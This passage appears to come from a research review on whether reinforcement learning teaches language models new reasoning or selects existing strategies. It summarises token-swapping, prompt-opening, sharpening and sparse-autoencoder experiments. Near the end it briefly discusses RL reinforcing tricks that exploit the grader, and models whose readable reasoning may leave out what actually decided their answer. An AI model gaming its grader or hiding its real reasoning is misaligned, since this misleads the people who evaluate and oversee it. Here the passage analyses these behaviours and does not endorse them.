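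Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that RL gives models new capabilities, because they count a model as unable to solve a problem if it fails after extensive sampling. A supporter of the selection view could accept all their numbers and say that RL improved existing skills, so the disagreement is about how to describe the change in probabilities.

Some of the "impossible" problems may also have been ones the model could solve, but too rarely to succeed within the limit of 128 attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.24%, as in their own example, would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, which Yue and colleagues consider a realistic number, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

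Multiplying the success rates of the steps can't be the whole explanation either. In Qu's experiment with digit strings, two models could perform each operation almost perfectly, so multiplying the rates would have predicted success nearly every time on problems that combined them, but the models never solved one. The calculation depends on the model trying the steps in order. Practice on single steps may not teach a model to do that instead of jumping to an answer, or to recognise that a problem calls for both operations.

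While RL improved some skills, it also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single steps they had previously mastered. Qwen models mostly avoided this. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to an objective that averages reward over all problems, as in the two-problem example.

The case that RL creates strategies is strongest when "new" means a new combination of known skills. This sense of "new" is not trivial, since most new proofs consist of steps that mathematicians already knew, and people still call them discoveries.

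### Changing one token in 25

In another test of what RL contributes, Zhang and colleagues changed the 4-billion-parameter base model's text a little at a time and measured how much of RL's improvement appeared. In their main run, RL had raised this model's accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

In the central experiment, both models received the same text at every step, and a program compared the tokens to which they assigned the highest probability. It sampled the next token from the base model unless the two disagreed, in which case it used the RL model's choice. They disagreed at about 4% of positions, so the base model supplied about 96% of the tokens. This hybrid solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. On the easier MATH problems, the same method recovered between 86.5% and all of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

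The results below compare several changes to the base model's text. The third column is the share of RL's gain that each change recovered.

| Method | One attempt correct (%) | Share of gain (%) | Solved within 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Opening with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35 | 35.0 |
| "Alright", then base model's top choice where the models disagree | 14.7 | 51 | 36.7 |
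| RL model's choice where the models disagree | 18.4 | 90.5 | 43.3 |
| RL model | 19.3 | 100 | 40.0 |
| Sharpened sampling at selected positions | 9.8 | none | 24.2 |
| Forced "Wait" | 4.5 | none | 20.8 |

The RL model supplied only 4 per cent of the hybrid's tokens, but the hybrid's responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so this came to roughly 250 tokens per response. Each one also affected all the text that followed, because the base model continued from it. The base model's own responses averaged only about 3,200 tokens, so the RL model's tokens led it to write almost twice as much.

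The researchers examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, and these were often just rephrasings. Openings and reflective words such as "Wait" made up less than 3%. In one response, the base model had added 404 and 405, and the RL model's "Wait" led to a check for double counting. It is hard to know which of the many small wording changes mattered.

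Sharpened sampling tests whether RL merely makes the base model more confident in what it already prefers. Karan and Du introduced the method in 2025 as power sampling. It raises the probability of each whole response to a power, here 4, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm repeatedly rewrites part of a response and keeps or rejects each change by comparing probabilities.

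Karan and Du reported that sharpening came close to GRPO on MATH. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it recovered 18% to 27% of RL's gain on MATH and brought no consistent gain on AIME. With the larger Qwen3 model, it lowered accuracy. On long AIME solutions, it also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and led to more repetitive loops. A longer response limit might have helped, since all the methods were limited to 8,192 tokens.

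The failure of sharpening on AIME is evidence against the idea that RL only makes a model more confident, but not against the idea that reward selects among existing strategies. Sharpening, like sampling from the chess imitator at a low temperature, strengthens whatever the model already prefers, which on hard problems is often a wrong answer. Reward from a verifier can strengthen a right answer even if it is less common.

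With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid also did better than either model alone, solving 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Choosing at random between the two models for each whole response gave only 61.5%. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 11 points. Its lead over the RL model is less likely to be due to chance. If that lead holds up, the RL model's choices are useful in more problems than one would infer from its own pass@256, which is also lowered by the model's loss of variety. The hybrid runs both models at every token, so it is a research tool rather than a compute-efficient way to solve problems.

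### A word that starts the right kind of text

The word "Alright" has no mathematical content, so its effect in these experiments seems strange. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found an even larger effect and traced it to the model's training text.

The researchers worked mainly with Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data are public. Without changing its parameters, they made it begin every response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", and its accuracy on MATH rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained with RL scored 75%. Making Qwen3-14B open with "Alright" and a comma, again without changing its parameters, raised its score from 72% to 87%.

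They found these openings without an answer key. They listed the 20 that each base model was most likely to write, sampled 16 answers per opening to each of 30 training problems, and picked the opening whose answers agreed most often. RL made the same openings more common. Olmo was much more likely after RL to begin with the full stop and blank line and then "Okay", and its predictions before and after RL differed most at the first two tokens. Once the opening was fixed, 300 steps of further RL brought little extra improvement.

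The effect comes from Olmo's mid-training data. These contain many synthetic worked solutions, and 83% of them begin with "Okay". To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of mid-training text and trained the model again. The model then scored 37.2% on MATH when its responses started with "Chicken", close to the 38.3% for "Okay". Without the edit, starting with "Chicken" gave 2.4%.

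This is a very clear case of selection. The model had learned from text a long, careful way of solving problems and several hastier ones. The opening determined which one it used, and RL made the useful opening more likely. The parity experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues had the same structure, with reliable long answers and short guesses.

The opening accounts for nearly all of RL's gain in Olmo but only 35% in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The two studies used different models, RL problems and limits on response length, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Still, the smaller effect on the 120 AIME problems is a reason not to treat the Olmo result as general. On those problems, the RL model's choices after the opening added another 5.2 points, more than the opening itself did.

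### Knowing when

If a base model can already check its work, go back and try another approach, RL might teach it when to use these skills. Venhoff and others argued for this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). Hu and colleagues describe the same conclusion in their survey and mention related work that found directions inside base models corresponding to backtracking. RL therefore didn't have to build that ability from scratch.

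Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate the RL model with simple rules, and their results suggest that timing matters a lot. An interruption helps only if something has gone wrong, and otherwise does harm. The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, and the base model only 0.3 times. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" whenever it began a new heading after a formula cut its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. A rule that inserted the word whenever it was among the five most probable tokens gave an accuracy of 6.25%, and every response with six or more insertions was wrong.

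These failures fit Venhoff's account but don't confirm it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a better test, which would borrow only the reflective words from the RL model, at the positions where that model produces them, and compare the result with that of a rule that inserts such words equally often. Most of the tokens they borrowed weren't reflective words, so RL must have changed more than when the model reflects.

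If the idea that reward selects existing strategies is roughly right, it fits the common view of knowledge and strategy quite well. Text supplies examples of checking and backtracking, but the best time to use them depends on the mistakes a particular model makes, and the model learns about those from its own attempts.

### Changes inside the network

Researchers can also look for new abilities in a model's internal state. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite such a list as the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns are called features, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as the end of a paragraph.

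Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one dictionary on the internal states of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, before RL and at 12 points during it. Because the dictionary stayed the same, they could follow each of its 12,288 features through RL.

Only about ten features changed much, and the changes were largest near the output. The features that became stronger responded to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that became weaker responded more to things mentioned in the problem and to connecting text. This suggests that RL mostly changed how the model laid out its work.

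A test with two ways of marking answers supports this. The reward required the right answer inside a particular pair of tags or a box, so the researchers recorded how often the model used that format, how often it was right in that format, and how often it was right in any format. They then took the original model and strengthened the same features that RL had strengthened.

| Model | Right, in the required format (%) | Right, in any format (%) | Used the format (%) |
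|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Before RL, features strengthened | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Accuracy more than tripled on the measure that RL rewarded, but rose only about 3 points when answers were graded regardless of format. Strengthening a few features had much the same effect as RL, which Du and colleagues take as evidence that RL mainly draws out existing ability. In this run, RL mostly drew out the habit of putting answers where the grader checked for them.

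Longer training improved accuracy somewhat more. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the model answered correctly 40.8% of the time, counting answers in any format, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that test. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, so the model learned formatting quickly and improved its reasoning more slowly. An experiment that stops early would therefore tend to miss any reasoning that RL can teach.

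For a second model, Du and colleagues picked out 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5%. Putting worked examples in the original model's prompt improved its GSM8K accuracy almost as much as RL did, from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after RL. On the harder MATH problems, examples helped much less than RL, raising accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL.

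Some of the change is harder to describe as formatting. Removing a small group of features that the trained model used for arithmetic lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. Strengthening the arithmetic features in the original model, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal state, recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through RL. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the original. RL seems to have taught the model to keep a computation going, which the fixed pattern couldn't reproduce.

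Hu and colleagues also cite a study by Park and others of attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information from one place in the text to another. SFT and distillation brought many new heads into use for reasoning, while GRPO brought in far fewer, which is consistent with the small weight changes during RL. However, none of these research methods can easily establish that a feature is new. Researchers can use a shared dictionary to see that a pattern has grown stronger, but a new way of combining old patterns over hundreds of tokens might not appear in it as a separate feature. The causal results from Du and colleagues are also clear only for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

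### How much of a model's ability comes from imitation

Some people conclude more broadly from results like these that imitation still supplies most of what language models can do. Specifying one particular 100-token solution in Instella's vocabulary takes about 1,700 bits of information. If pre-training raises the chance of success to one in 1,000, RL has to supply only the last 10 bits. Even the 20-step problem, where RL raised the chance from 10⁻²⁰ to 36%, needs only about 65 bits from RL. The 1,700 figure is too high because there are usually many correct solutions, and much of it is spelling and grammar, but the gap is still large. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero built its whole understanding of the game from reward in a few days.

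Supporters of this view also point out that models mostly reason in readable language. Rewarding correct answers doesn't push a model to stay readable, so if RL had transformed the models, their reasoning should have drifted much further from ordinary text than R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese. Supporters make a similar argument about goals. Imitation gives a model roughly human dispositions, including human faults, while RL reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks that exploit the grader. They infer that models are still fairly human in character because imitation still shapes them more than RL does, and that more RL would make them less so.

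The inference from readable text is not very secure. A model may write ordinary sentences while choosing them by criteria that no human uses, or leave out the considerations that decided its answer. It may also keep using language because the written text carries intermediate results from one token to the next over a long solution. The inference about goals has a further weakness, because a goal can take very few bits to specify. Training 13 parameters was enough to change a model's mathematics scores considerably, so RL may still have a large effect on behaviour even though it supplies a small share of the information. Imitation doesn't guarantee good dispositions either, because the training text includes plenty of liars and villains.

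Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and from RL runs that are short by the standards of the largest developers. A direct test would sample a frontier model from 2026 and its base model perhaps 1,000 times each on problems that are hard for both, and have people or programs check the reasoning as well as the answers. No such comparison appears to be public, and outside researchers can't easily run one because the developers seldom release the base models.
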